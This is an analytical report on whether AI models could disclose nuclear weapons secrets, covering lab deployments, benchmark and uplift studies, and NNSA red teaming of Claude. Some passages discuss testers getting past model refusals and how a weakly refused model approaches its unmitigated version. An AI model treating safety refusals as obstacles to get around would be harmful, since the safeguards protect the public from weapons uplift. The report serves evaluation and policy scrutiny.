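A model can also combine public facts into a conclusion that none of its sources contains. Officials may classify that conclusion as a compilation even if none of the individual facts is secret. This route is harder to close than the others because the developer has no single document to remove.

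Researchers at Los Alamos increasingly have AI propose new compounds and materials for them to test, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Testing lets them find out which proposals are wrong, but an outsider working on a weapon design would usually have no such check.

Errors also build up over a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten steps of a ten-step chain right only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make a large difference to this route, even without new source material. There is little public evidence about weapons, because the people best able to judge a conclusion must keep what they know secret.

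### Documents supplied by a user

A user can paste or upload a document and ask the model to explain it, correct it or combine it with others. This directly helps only someone who already has the document, but it could still matter to a state like Libya, which bought so much from Khan.

The document also goes to the computers of the company that runs the model. The company may store it for a time or use it in later training, depending on the contract and the user's settings. An employee who pasted a classified report into a public chatbot would therefore disclose it to the company, even if the model never repeated any of it.

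The clearest public examples come from civil nuclear power. Nuclear Newswire's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* describes agreements by two government laboratories, Oak Ridge and Idaho. Idaho is working with Microsoft to speed up permits and licences using the company's cloud computers. According to the AI Now Institute, the reactor maker Westinghouse has trained a model on its proprietary nuclear data. Most paperwork for a power reactor is unrelated to weapon design, but some of it can be commercially sensitive or subject to export controls.

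### Commercial models at the weapons laboratories

The remaining route is for a government to install a commercial model on a network that holds classified data, as the American weapons laboratories have done.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the U.S. national laboratories to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Los Alamos would share the supercomputer with scientists from Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were in ordinary science, medicine, energy and cybersecurity. OpenAI also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security work, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons.

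Vox reports that in May 2025 OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the parameters of a model called o3. Scientists first used it for a wide range of research, and the laboratory then moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) says the laboratory had always planned this.

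Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, its classified machine, and gave the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats as examples of its work. According to Vox, Venado simulates how a weapon would respond to unusual stress, which matters because the United States no longer tests weapons by exploding them. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could also help make weapon components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

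Vox reports that the model can now use highly sensitive weapons data. A Vox reporter also saw an archive of nuclear data so sensitive that Los Alamos keeps it on physical media, away from any accessible network. The model therefore cannot read everything at the laboratory, which has not said publicly which files the model can read.

The NNSA started red teaming Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in April 2024, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). By August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic has also rolled out Claude at Livermore and announced a multi-year partnership with the Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission, the Department's programme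 for using AI in science. The company says that Claude could draw on fifty years of the Department's research, but it does not say that any of this research is classified or that Livermore uses Claude for weapons work.

A presidential order then interrupted the relationship. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. As announced, the order covered the Department of Energy, and the phase-out period ended in late August. The Pentagon separately declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to challenge the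 designation in court, and that it was unclear how widely the Pentagon would apply it.

Meanwhile, other companies gained access to classified military networks. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that seven technology companies had agreements by May. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) names Nvidia, Google and SpaceX among the companies with new deals. Approval does not cover every network. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), published in August, describes a military version of ChatGPT that is for unclassified work only. The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's agreements do not show what AI the laboratories are using.

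Los Alamos planned to start two more AI supercomputers in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. It wanted them partly because moving Venado to the classified network had cut off several open research projects.

### Whether classified data can flow back

The o3 on Venado and the o3 that OpenAI offered to the public are separate copies. The laboratory runs its copy on its own computer, which has no connection to the internet. If a physicist gives it a classified report, the text enters the model's temporary working memory but does not change its parameters. Nothing the physicist types can reach the public copy unless a person carries it out of the laboratory.

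Unlike reading data, training on it changes a model's parameters. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, summarising a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, says that language models on classified military networks had until then only read secret data. The Pentagon was planning to let companies train copies on it in secure data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says these copies would be separate versions for military use. If anyone trained a copy on Restricted Data, its parameters might be classified, and the copy could not lawfully become a public product.

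What has happened at Los Alamos is less clear. Vox writes that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now training data for AI, but doesn't say which AI. It may mean specialised models that the laboratory built itself, or it may be saying loosely that o3 can read the data. The Decoder's account suggests that training a commercial language model on classified data would have been new in 2026, though it concerns the Pentagon rather than Los Alamos.

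The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI involves the company more closely than the Venado arrangement appears to. OpenAI provides the model through a cloud service, runs and updates its own safeguards, and keeps security-cleared employees involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. Those employees might learn what the military uses the model for. The law forbids them to pass on secrets, but that only works if they obey it. Venado has the added protection of not being connected to the internet.

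Officials can also choose to share unclassified material. When the NNSA helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear conversations, it gave the company example prompts without sharing classified information. The prompts were used to generate hundreds of test cases, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

All these descriptions come from the companies and agencies involved or from reporters who relied on them, and outsiders can't inspect a classified network to check them. A closed network makes an accidental leak into a public chatbot very unlikely, but it gives less protection against an insider who deliberately copies something.

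### The objection to companies' access

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks that private AI companies are gaining access to sensitive government data that they are not fit to protect. In a report for the institute, she and her co-author Guerra argue that using a commercial model for nuclear licensing or weapons work means giving nuclear secrets to its developer, either as training data or as input. They cite OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories as an example. They say AI companies have no experience classifying nuclear information or preventing its misuse. They also say that the companies' models are insecure because people keep finding ways around the safeguards, and that a model trained on secrets would retain traces of them in its parameters. Khlaaf and Guerra add that legislators and regulators have not adapted export controls to these risks.

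Khlaaf and Guerra's account does not fit Venado well. OpenAI took its model's parameters to the laboratory, so the laboratory did not have to send its data to OpenAI. Giving data to a model is the same as giving it to the developer only if the developer runs the model or can see its records. Their account fits much better when a reactor company uses a commercial cloud service. One of their better pieces of evidence is Microsoft's statement that AI for nuclear licensing needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licensing files. They overstate the similarity when they call the knowledge behind power plants and weapons analogous, since a power plant's paperwork does not explain how to design a bomb. The technology for producing fissile material does overlap, though, and many export controls exist for that reason.

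OpenAI came closest to addressing these worries ten months before the report, when it announced the agreement. It promised a "careful and selective review" of nuclear security uses and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. This partly answers the worry about misuse but not the worry about access, because reviewers have to know something about the uses they review. Anthropic can point out that the NNSA withheld its classified information while the two built the classifier, but that project was narrow and is little guide to how a laboratory would use Claude.

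Los Alamos officials mostly defend the arrangement by saying it is useful. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences there, told Vox that for the first time the laboratory is not leading on a technology of this scale. If he is right, the government has to use private companies' models or accept weaker ones.

The laboratories depend on their suppliers even if no secret ever reaches one. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said he was surprised by how fast people came to depend on the new tool. The ban on Anthropic shows how quickly a political dispute can threaten such a tool. Separate networks also do not address Khlaaf and Guerra's broader complaint that these arrangements give private companies too much power over public infrastructure and knowledge.

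### Restricted Data and public models

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has trained a commercially available model on Restricted Data, or that such a model has disclosed any. Khlaaf and Guerra describe the danger but cite no case, though they would have had good reason to.

Some Restricted Data has probably reached the public web by accident, and a developer could have collected it without knowing. A model trained on it might still be unable to reproduce it. If a model did disclose a secret, that would not prove the secret was in its training data, since the model could have derived it from public facts.

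The lack of evidence of a disclosure is only slightly reassuring, because a disclosure would probably stay out of the news. Neither the user who received a genuine secret nor the company would be likely to recognise it. Officials can't confirm a true report without giving the secret away. They can't safely deny false reports either, because if they denied every one, people would soon learn that silence meant a report was true.

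Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some public model has disclosed Restricted Data. If the public would hear about 90% of such disclosures, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the public would hear about only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Nobody outside the government knows what share of disclosures the public would hear about, but the secrecy rules probably keep it low.

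Published accounts of official testing add little information. Axios reports that Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found in its first tests of Claude because the work was too sensitive. The company would have had the same reason to withhold the results whether the testers had found nothing or something serious.

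## What unclassified tests of AI models have measured

Official testers publish little, so most public measurements come from companies and civilian scientists who had no access to classified information. Their tests range from one person questioning a chatbot to a controlled trial in which 135 volunteers planned how to acquire and smuggle nuclear material. Most of the tests measure whether a model answers nuclear questions correctly. Few measure uplift, which requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

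### Informal trials

The easiest test is to question a chatbot and have someone knowledgeable read the answers. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has tried this informally and found the output garbled. He is a better judge than most people, but his finding applies only to the models he tried and the questions he asked, and later models may do better. Other testers have got past a model's refusals, but that doesn't show that the answers they got were correct.

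### Civilian nuclear knowledge

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) used 100 expert-written questions about nuclear subjects and reported that even the best models of the time did "less than satisfactorily". People had to grade every answer on a five-level scale from correct to nonsensical, which made the benchmark slow to use.

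A team at Los Alamos has since made a larger test that a computer can score. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) has 1,239 questions on nuclear engineering, all based on one textbook. Of these, 750 need a yes or no, 206 a number and 283 a few words. Experts wrote some of the questions, others came from the book's exercises, and Meta's Llama 3 model generated the rest, after which people removed the faulty ones. The models tested generally did well on yes-or-no questions and much worse on calculations. Results on the short written answers varied from model to model.

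Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, which is 30% of the whole benchmark, so a good score on that part means less than it seems to. The poor results on calculation may be partly due to the instructions. In the sample calculation they print, Yuchi and colleagues tell the model to give only a number, without any reasoning. Language models, like people, generally make more mistakes in a long calculation if they can't write down the steps. A user who let the model work through the problem would probably get better answers than the benchmark suggests.

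Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows what is in a civilian textbook, not that it can do useful engineering work.

Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried models on tasks closer to real work. At a one-day workshop on 1 May 2025, 14 teams used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on problems in fusion and fission research (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models*). The models were good at summarising literature, spotting gaps in it and planning projects. One team wrote a detailed concept paper on AI for fusion reactors in a few hours. Another got a complete plan for a series of experiments, including a budget, but the plan had no technical detail.

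Most teams had trouble with details. None got code that was ready to use. One team's model predicted material degradation well with code in one programming language but had trouble writing it in Python. Models also gave wrong values for some physical quantities and cited papers incorrectly. A team that wanted new materials for fusion reactors got only known ones. Some teams tried programs that the government restricts, but they couldn't get a working input file for them however much they prompted the models.

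No team did the same task without a model for comparison, so the workshop didn't measure uplift. Almeldein and colleagues attribute the good results largely to the experts who directed the models. If that carries over to weapons work, a state with its own nuclear engineers would probably get more out of a model than a lone person would. But the workshop used models from spring 2025, and models have since become much better at writing code.

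### OpenAI's tests of o1

In December 2024, OpenAI published a system card (a safety report released with a new model) for its reasoning model o1. The card describes three tests of whether o1 could help someone create a nuclear weapon or a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion (OpenAI, 2024). The company used no classified information.

For the first test, nine specialists talked with a pre-mitigation model, a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. A senior member of the company's national security team recruited them, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. They learned OpenAI's four-level risk scale and took a 20-question quiz on it. They then tried to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and each conversation was rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. Judging by how OpenAI applied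 the scale to biology, Medium meant roughly that a model could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, and High that it could meaningfully help novices create one.

The specialists held 42 conversations, of which 32 were finally rated Low and 10 Medium. Four were first rated High, but additional experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings to Medium or Low. OpenAI then tried the prompts that had led to Medium or High ratings on the version it planned to release, which refused them all. OpenAI rated that version's nuclear and radiological risk as Low.

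The other two tests were sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The first set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The released o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20% on this set. The second set has 87 harder questions that require expert and tacit knowledge, calculation, and connections between fields. The released o1 got 70% of them right.

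OpenAI concluded that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it could not fully assess certain steps without classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help.

### Whether the o1 results support the conclusion

The conversations were a fairly severe test because the specialists knew what to ask and the model hadn't been trained to refuse. If they couldn't get serious help from it, a novice using the released version would probably have got less help. But specialists may underrate an answer that tells them nothing new, even if a novice would learn a lot from it.

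A sample of 42 conversations is also too small to rule out serious help that a model gives only occasionally. If 7% of such conversations deserved a final rating of High, the chance of finding none in 42 would be about 5% (0.93⁴²). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 7%. At that rate, someone who held 20 separate conversations would have roughly a three in four chance of getting serious help at least once.

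This calculation wrongly assumes that the 42 conversations were a random sample of the ones that people trying to build a weapon would have. Nine specialists held all of them, and one person's conversations are likely to resemble each other. Nine other specialists might have thought of questions that these nine missed.

The review process could also have biased the results downward. OpenAI describes a second opinion only for conversations first rated High or above, so reviewers could correct ratings that were too high but would not have caught a dangerous answer mistakenly rated Low. The four lowered ratings may all have been right, but it would have been fairer to review some of the Low conversations too.

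Because the tests were unclassified, the ratings are most reliable on subjects that the open literature covers well and least reliable on the details of weapon design that governments have tried hardest to protect. No specialist who had worked with Restricted Data could lawfully confirm an answer about a secret detail, and the others couldn't know whether it was right.

A more basic problem is that OpenAI reports no human score for either question set. Without one, readers can't tell whether a nuclear engineer, or a physics student with a search engine, would score above or below 70%. OpenAI did collect human scores for some of its biology tests. On one test of tacit knowledge, the median expert scored 57% and a consensus of experts scored 80%.

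Most of the 87 questions may not be about nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that they cover nine topics but lists ten. One is improvised nuclear devices and another is enrichment technology, which can produce fissile material. The others concern radiation exposure, radiological devices, sabotage, obtaining radioactive sources, and evading detectors. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions each topic has, so a model that scores 70% could have answered all of the questions on nuclear devices correctly, or none of them.

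The score is also imprecise. If Hecla had written another 87 questions of the same kind, o1 could easily have scored anywhere from 60% to 80% on them. And a test-taker can eliminate the options that look wrong, which makes choosing the best of several answers easier than producing one, as someone working on a weapon would have to do.

The tests suggest that OpenAI's safety training changed what o1 was willing to write more than what it knew. On the 87 questions, the version trained to refuse did about as well as the pre-mitigation version, which lacked that training. The Low rating therefore depends heavily on the refusals. A user who got around them would have something close to the pre-mitigation model. The specialists had ten conversations with that model that were rated Medium.

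OpenAI had good grounds for saying that its specialists found no serious help in what they could test. But its claim that the model "cannot" meaningfully assist went beyond that evidence, even with the qualification about classified information. The company's own system cards describe such results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

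### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI (2025) repeated all three tests on o3-mini, a smaller and faster model, in January 2025. Early the same year, it also tested deep research, a model that searches the web at length and writes a report, but only on the two sets of questions. The table gives the results. OpenAI gives the differences between models in per cent, but apparently means percentage points.

| Model | Expert conversations | 222 engineering questions | 87 expert questions |
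|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 42: 32 Low, 10 Medium | 20% above GPT-4o | 70% |
| o3-mini | 123: 61 Low, 54 Medium, 8 first rated High and later lowered | About the same as o1 | About 10% below o1 |
| Deep research | None reported | 3% above o1 | 74% |

At least 44% of the conversations with o3-mini received a final rating of Medium, compared with 24% for o1, although o3-mini did worse on the harder questions. The difference is more likely to come from the raters than from o3-mini being more helpful in conversation despite knowing less. An outside company, Scale, recruited the ten experts for o3-mini, whereas OpenAI itself had found the nine for o1. The new group may have asked different questions or applied the rating scale more strictly. If so, the ratings can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another. Because there were more conversations with o3-mini, the upper limit on the rate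 of High ratings is lower. None of the 123 conversations received a final rating of High, which would rule out rates above about 2.4% if they were a random sample, but that assumption is again doubtful.

Deep research scored only four percentage points higher than o1 on the 87 questions, a difference of three or four questions. OpenAI says that the questions and answers are not online, so the model couldn't look them up, but it could search for background information. The small gain may mean that o1 had already learned most of what public pages say about these subjects. Or the questions that deep research still got wrong may have depended on knowledge that nobody has put online, as Hecla intended for at least some of them.

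The deep research card also notes that fissile material is hard to get, which is a reason to worry less about any model, whatever its score.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini under a revised safety policy. Its earlier policy had treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category. The system card for the new models lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these includes nuclear weapons, so they no longer require a nuclear test result. OpenAI may still run nuclear tests and publish the results.

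The published scores for o1, o3-mini and deep research are more than 18 months old, and developers have since released far more capable models. Current models may therefore be able to score higher than 74%.

### Nuclear risk under the CBRN label

Developers often report all CBRN risks together, so a reader may assume that a CBRN test included nuclear questions. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) judged Amazon's model safe for public release after CBRN tests. They say that Amazon's CBRN data include nuclear prompts, but they report results only for biology and chemistry. The closest topic to a nuclear subject that they mention is radiochemistry, which is among the topics of two published benchmarks. All 120 prompts in the part involving human experts were about biology or delivery systems.

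For Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) again used automated benchmarks only in biology and chemistry. They also hired Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to run an uplift study with nearly 800 participants in all four areas. The study found that the model was below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear weapons, though the report gives no nuclear figures. But it found a meaningful gain in planning radiological attacks, and Amazon added filters and monitoring in response.

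Anthropic ran an earlier trial that covered all four areas. According to a survey of uplift studies by Gupta and colleagues, it took place in 2024 and had 30 experts work under three conditions, using versions of Claude 3 with and without training to refuse. It found no significant uplift. If Anthropic divided the experts evenly, each group had about ten people to cover four kinds of weapon, so very few can have worked on nuclear tasks. It is also unclear how well controlled the trial was, because Gupta and colleagues call it a controlled trial in their table but write elsewhere that Anthropic's assessment had no control group.

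Developers give most attention to chemical and biological risks, but even there their reporting of tests is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that proposed a reporting standard for such tests and found that no developer's report fully met it. OpenAI says in its o3-mini system card that it focuses on chemical and biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence about nuclear risks to check.

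### The controlled trial with a nuclear task

The best public evidence on nuclear uplift is still the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues, which found no material gain on the nuclear task. Volunteers were allowed to have taken at most two courses in nuclear science, and many may have taken none, since there was no minimum. Each played a smuggler with a $75,000 budget who wanted enough fissile material for one weapon and had to move it across a border.

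On the first day, one group of 44 people wrote a plan with an ordinary search engine, and a second group of 46 wrote one with the model. A third group of 45 wrote a plan with the search engine that day and revised it with the model on a second day.

Two technical and two operational specialists usually marked each plan. On average, the technical specialists gave plans written or revised with the model an 8% chance of getting the material to its destination, and the operational specialists gave them 14%. Both figures had to reach 17% for the model to count as reliable help. Gupta and colleagues based that threshold on 23 known thefts or transfers of high-risk nuclear material, in four of which the material was not recovered. Expert estimates are a rough guide to what would happen, but these give no sign that the model made success likely.

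The comparison between the third group's two versions favored the model. Those volunteers had four extra hours and a second look at their own work, which would improve many plans even without AI. No group revised its plans using only a search engine, so any improvement could have come from the extra time rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues still found no material gain on the nuclear task, which makes the nuclear result more convincing.

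The trial was less good at detecting moderate gains. Suppose that the experts' marks had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, so that a typical plan was about 20 points from the average, and that Gupta and colleagues corrected for 20 comparisons. The difference between the 46 people who had the model and the 89 who wrote plans without it would then have had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant, slightly more than the 10 points that the researchers required in any case. Under these assumptions, the trial would miss a true gain of 10 points more often than it detected one. Its actual sensitivity may have been better or worse.

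The nuclear result may not be clear-cut. Among their recommendations for follow-up, Gupta and colleagues give medium priority to finding out why the model helped users reach expert-level plans in a nuclear "calibration test". This apparently conflicts with the main result, so it would be useful to know what the test involved, but they don't explain it.

Amazon's two reports may also describe the same research. Both involved Nemesys Insights, and both found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues don't name their model, and they count 527 participants, while the report on Nova 2.0 Lite counts nearly 800. Until Amazon explains how the reports are related, it would be a mistake to treat their nuclear findings as independent confirmation of each other.

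Studies in biology give reason for caution about written tests. According to the survey by Gupta and colleagues, Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer as novices without them. Hong and colleagues, also in 2026, gave 153 novices laboratory work and found that using a model brought no significant gain on the main measure, although people with a model did modestly better at some intermediate steps. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but a large gain on computer tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a similar gain in the laboratory. Building a nuclear weapon involves far more practical work than either study did.

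Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of AI uplift with human participants. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and the other was Anthropic's mixed trial. Google and xAI ran none of the ten, though the list does not cover any automated tests they may have published. No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether a model helps people design a nuclear weapon, and the secrecy rules would make it hard for a company without clearances to run such a trial.

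## What government testing with classified knowledge has disclosed

The NNSA can run tests that a company without security clearances can't. Its specialists began questioning Claude in April 2024, but neither they nor Anthropic appears to have published any results. The public knows only when some of the tests took place, who ordered them and what followed.

### Why the testers need clearances

Someone who grades a model's answer about weapon design has to decide whether it is correct and whether it is sensitive. A correct answer may be harmless because it is already in textbooks, and an answer full of mistakes may still contain one true statement that the government keeps secret. Only a person who knows what is secret can make both judgements reliably.

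The government's assessment of a model's answers may also be classified, since confirming a correct answer can do more damage than the answer itself. Calling an answer wrong can help an adversary too, because it rules out a mistake. If a model gave ten competing answers and officials publicly rejected nine, readers could infer that the tenth was correct. The questions can also be sensitive, because an expert's questions show which problems matter.

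The tests therefore have to run on a government system that the developer can't see into. The developer supplies the model but may never learn exactly how it answered.

### The tests of Claude

The NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. A pilot programme due to run until February 2025 also allowed it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. When Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024, it told Axios it believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

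The NNSA and Anthropic explained why they were testing but not what they had found. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, spoke of a "national security imperative" to find out whether AI could produce output that posed a nuclear or radiological risk. Anthropic said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it does not seem to have said publicly whether it did.

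Anthropic gave a fuller account in August 2025. After NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, the agency and Anthropic began to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. The NNSA used its red teaming results to list signs that a conversation might be concerning, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it. The list is the most concrete product of the tests that either side has described. But it concerns what users ask, and officials could have written it whether or not Claude's answers were useful.

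Anthropic also said that the evaluations were continuing, so they had gone on after the pilot ended and a new president took office. It did not say which models the NNSA had tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Seven months later, the future of the tests was in doubt. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The ban did not necessarily end the tests, since an agency can test a product without relying on it, but neither side seems to have said publicly whether it did.

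Less is known about which other developers have had such tests. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that a comprehensive evaluation of o1 would need the Energy Department's help, which suggests that o1 had not had one by then. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, examine their models for national security risks, but nuclear risk was soon outside the institute's remit. Other companies may have worked with the NNSA without announcing it, as Anthropic did for the first seven months.

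### Who ordered the tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan and develop tools for evaluating whether AI could generate output that posed nuclear or other threats. He also required developers of very large models to report their own red teaming to the government. The dangers he listed for those reports included biological weapons and hacking but not nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

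By then the NNSA had more detailed instructions. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the AI Safety Institute the unclassified testing of most dangers but expressly left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. He told the Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek to develop:

- facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data
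- automated tests, and a way for specialists to question models themselves
- legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models into those facilities quickly.

The NNSA was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it would also test versions it had trained further or altered to perform better, which would better indicate what a determined user could get from a model. Developers took part voluntarily. Jill Hruby, who then led the NNSA, said the government had "a responsibility to evaluate its potential impacts", according to CleanTechnica (2024).

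The Department also had to send the President an assessment at least once a year, with the first due by 21 July 2025. Each assessment had to summarise the findings on each model, say whether corrective action was needed, and judge whether the test methods were adequate. No version of such an assessment appears to be public.

Trump kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's duties include developing and conducting evaluations with the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The description of this duty does not mention nuclear weapons.

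In June 2026 Trump issued two documents on AI and national security within four days. The first, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is an executive order on testing new models before release. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies, so it would not cover a model that was unusually good at nuclear engineering but mediocre at hacking. It does not mention nuclear risk or the Department of Energy, though it allows other agencies to help.

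The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which removed the only detailed public instruction to test AI models for nuclear risk. The new memorandum directs the Department of Energy and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red teaming, but their purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", a reason that has little to do with nuclear testing.

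This does not show that the tests stopped. Trump's memorandum leaves agencies' legal powers intact, so the NNSA keeps its authority to test models. He also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, which could contain new instructions on testing models' nuclear knowledge. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include testing. They report these exceptions to two presidential assistants, not to the public.

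The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for testing before release. It did not release the document or say what the tests measure or when they would begin, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking, which is consistent with the June order. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive, but his remark is not evidence that the model was tested for nuclear weapons knowledge.

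Little had changed by October. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu still describes a classified assessment of models' hacking ability. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. It still publishes other work, including October guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue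 AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What outsiders can infer

The NNSA tested Claude for more than a year and then helped to build a classifier, but this is weak evidence that it found something alarming. Officials who had found nothing serious would probably have done the same, because new models kept arriving, each possibly more capable than the last, and from October 2024 the NNSA had orders to keep testing. A classifier is also an easy precaution against future models.

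Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the testers found a serious risk. Suppose also that continued testing and a new classifier were 95% likely if the testers had found one, and 85% likely if they were merely cautious. After seeing both, that person should raise the estimate to about 22%. These figures are invented, but any two probabilities as close as 95% and 85% would give a similar result.

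The silence about results is no more informative. If officials announced every clean result, their silence would reveal the bad ones, so they have reason not to announce every clean result. They have the same reason not to deny every false report of a leak. The silence therefore doesn't show that the result was bad, even though Anthropic and the government may both have been glad to announce a clean one.

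In 2025 Anthropic retired the two models it had named, as it routinely does with older models, but it is not known to have withdrawn either because of the tests. The absence of a known withdrawal is only slight evidence against the worst possibility, that the NNSA found a public model giving serious help to anyone who asked, because the company could have changed the model's safeguards without explaining why. It also doesn't show what the models could do with their safeguards removed.

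The cancellation of Biden's memorandum is weak evidence that the tests found no serious danger. It might be stronger evidence if the tests had ended too, since a president who had heard about a serious danger would be unlikely to cancel the order to look for it. But the classified annex may have renewed that order, and outsiders don't know whether any assessment reached Trump.

### Results that officials could publish

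A disclosure would be useful if officials would probably make it after finding a serious risk and probably not otherwise, or the reverse. It would also have to avoid confirming any particular answer.

The yearly assessment already included a recommendation on corrective action, which officials could publish as a yes or a no for each model. Suppose they would say yes 90% of the time after finding a serious risk, and 10% of the time otherwise. A yes would then raise the 20% estimate to about 69%, and a no would lower it to about 3%. The public would learn far more from that answer than it has from two years of news about testing, and the answer would reveal nothing about weapon design.

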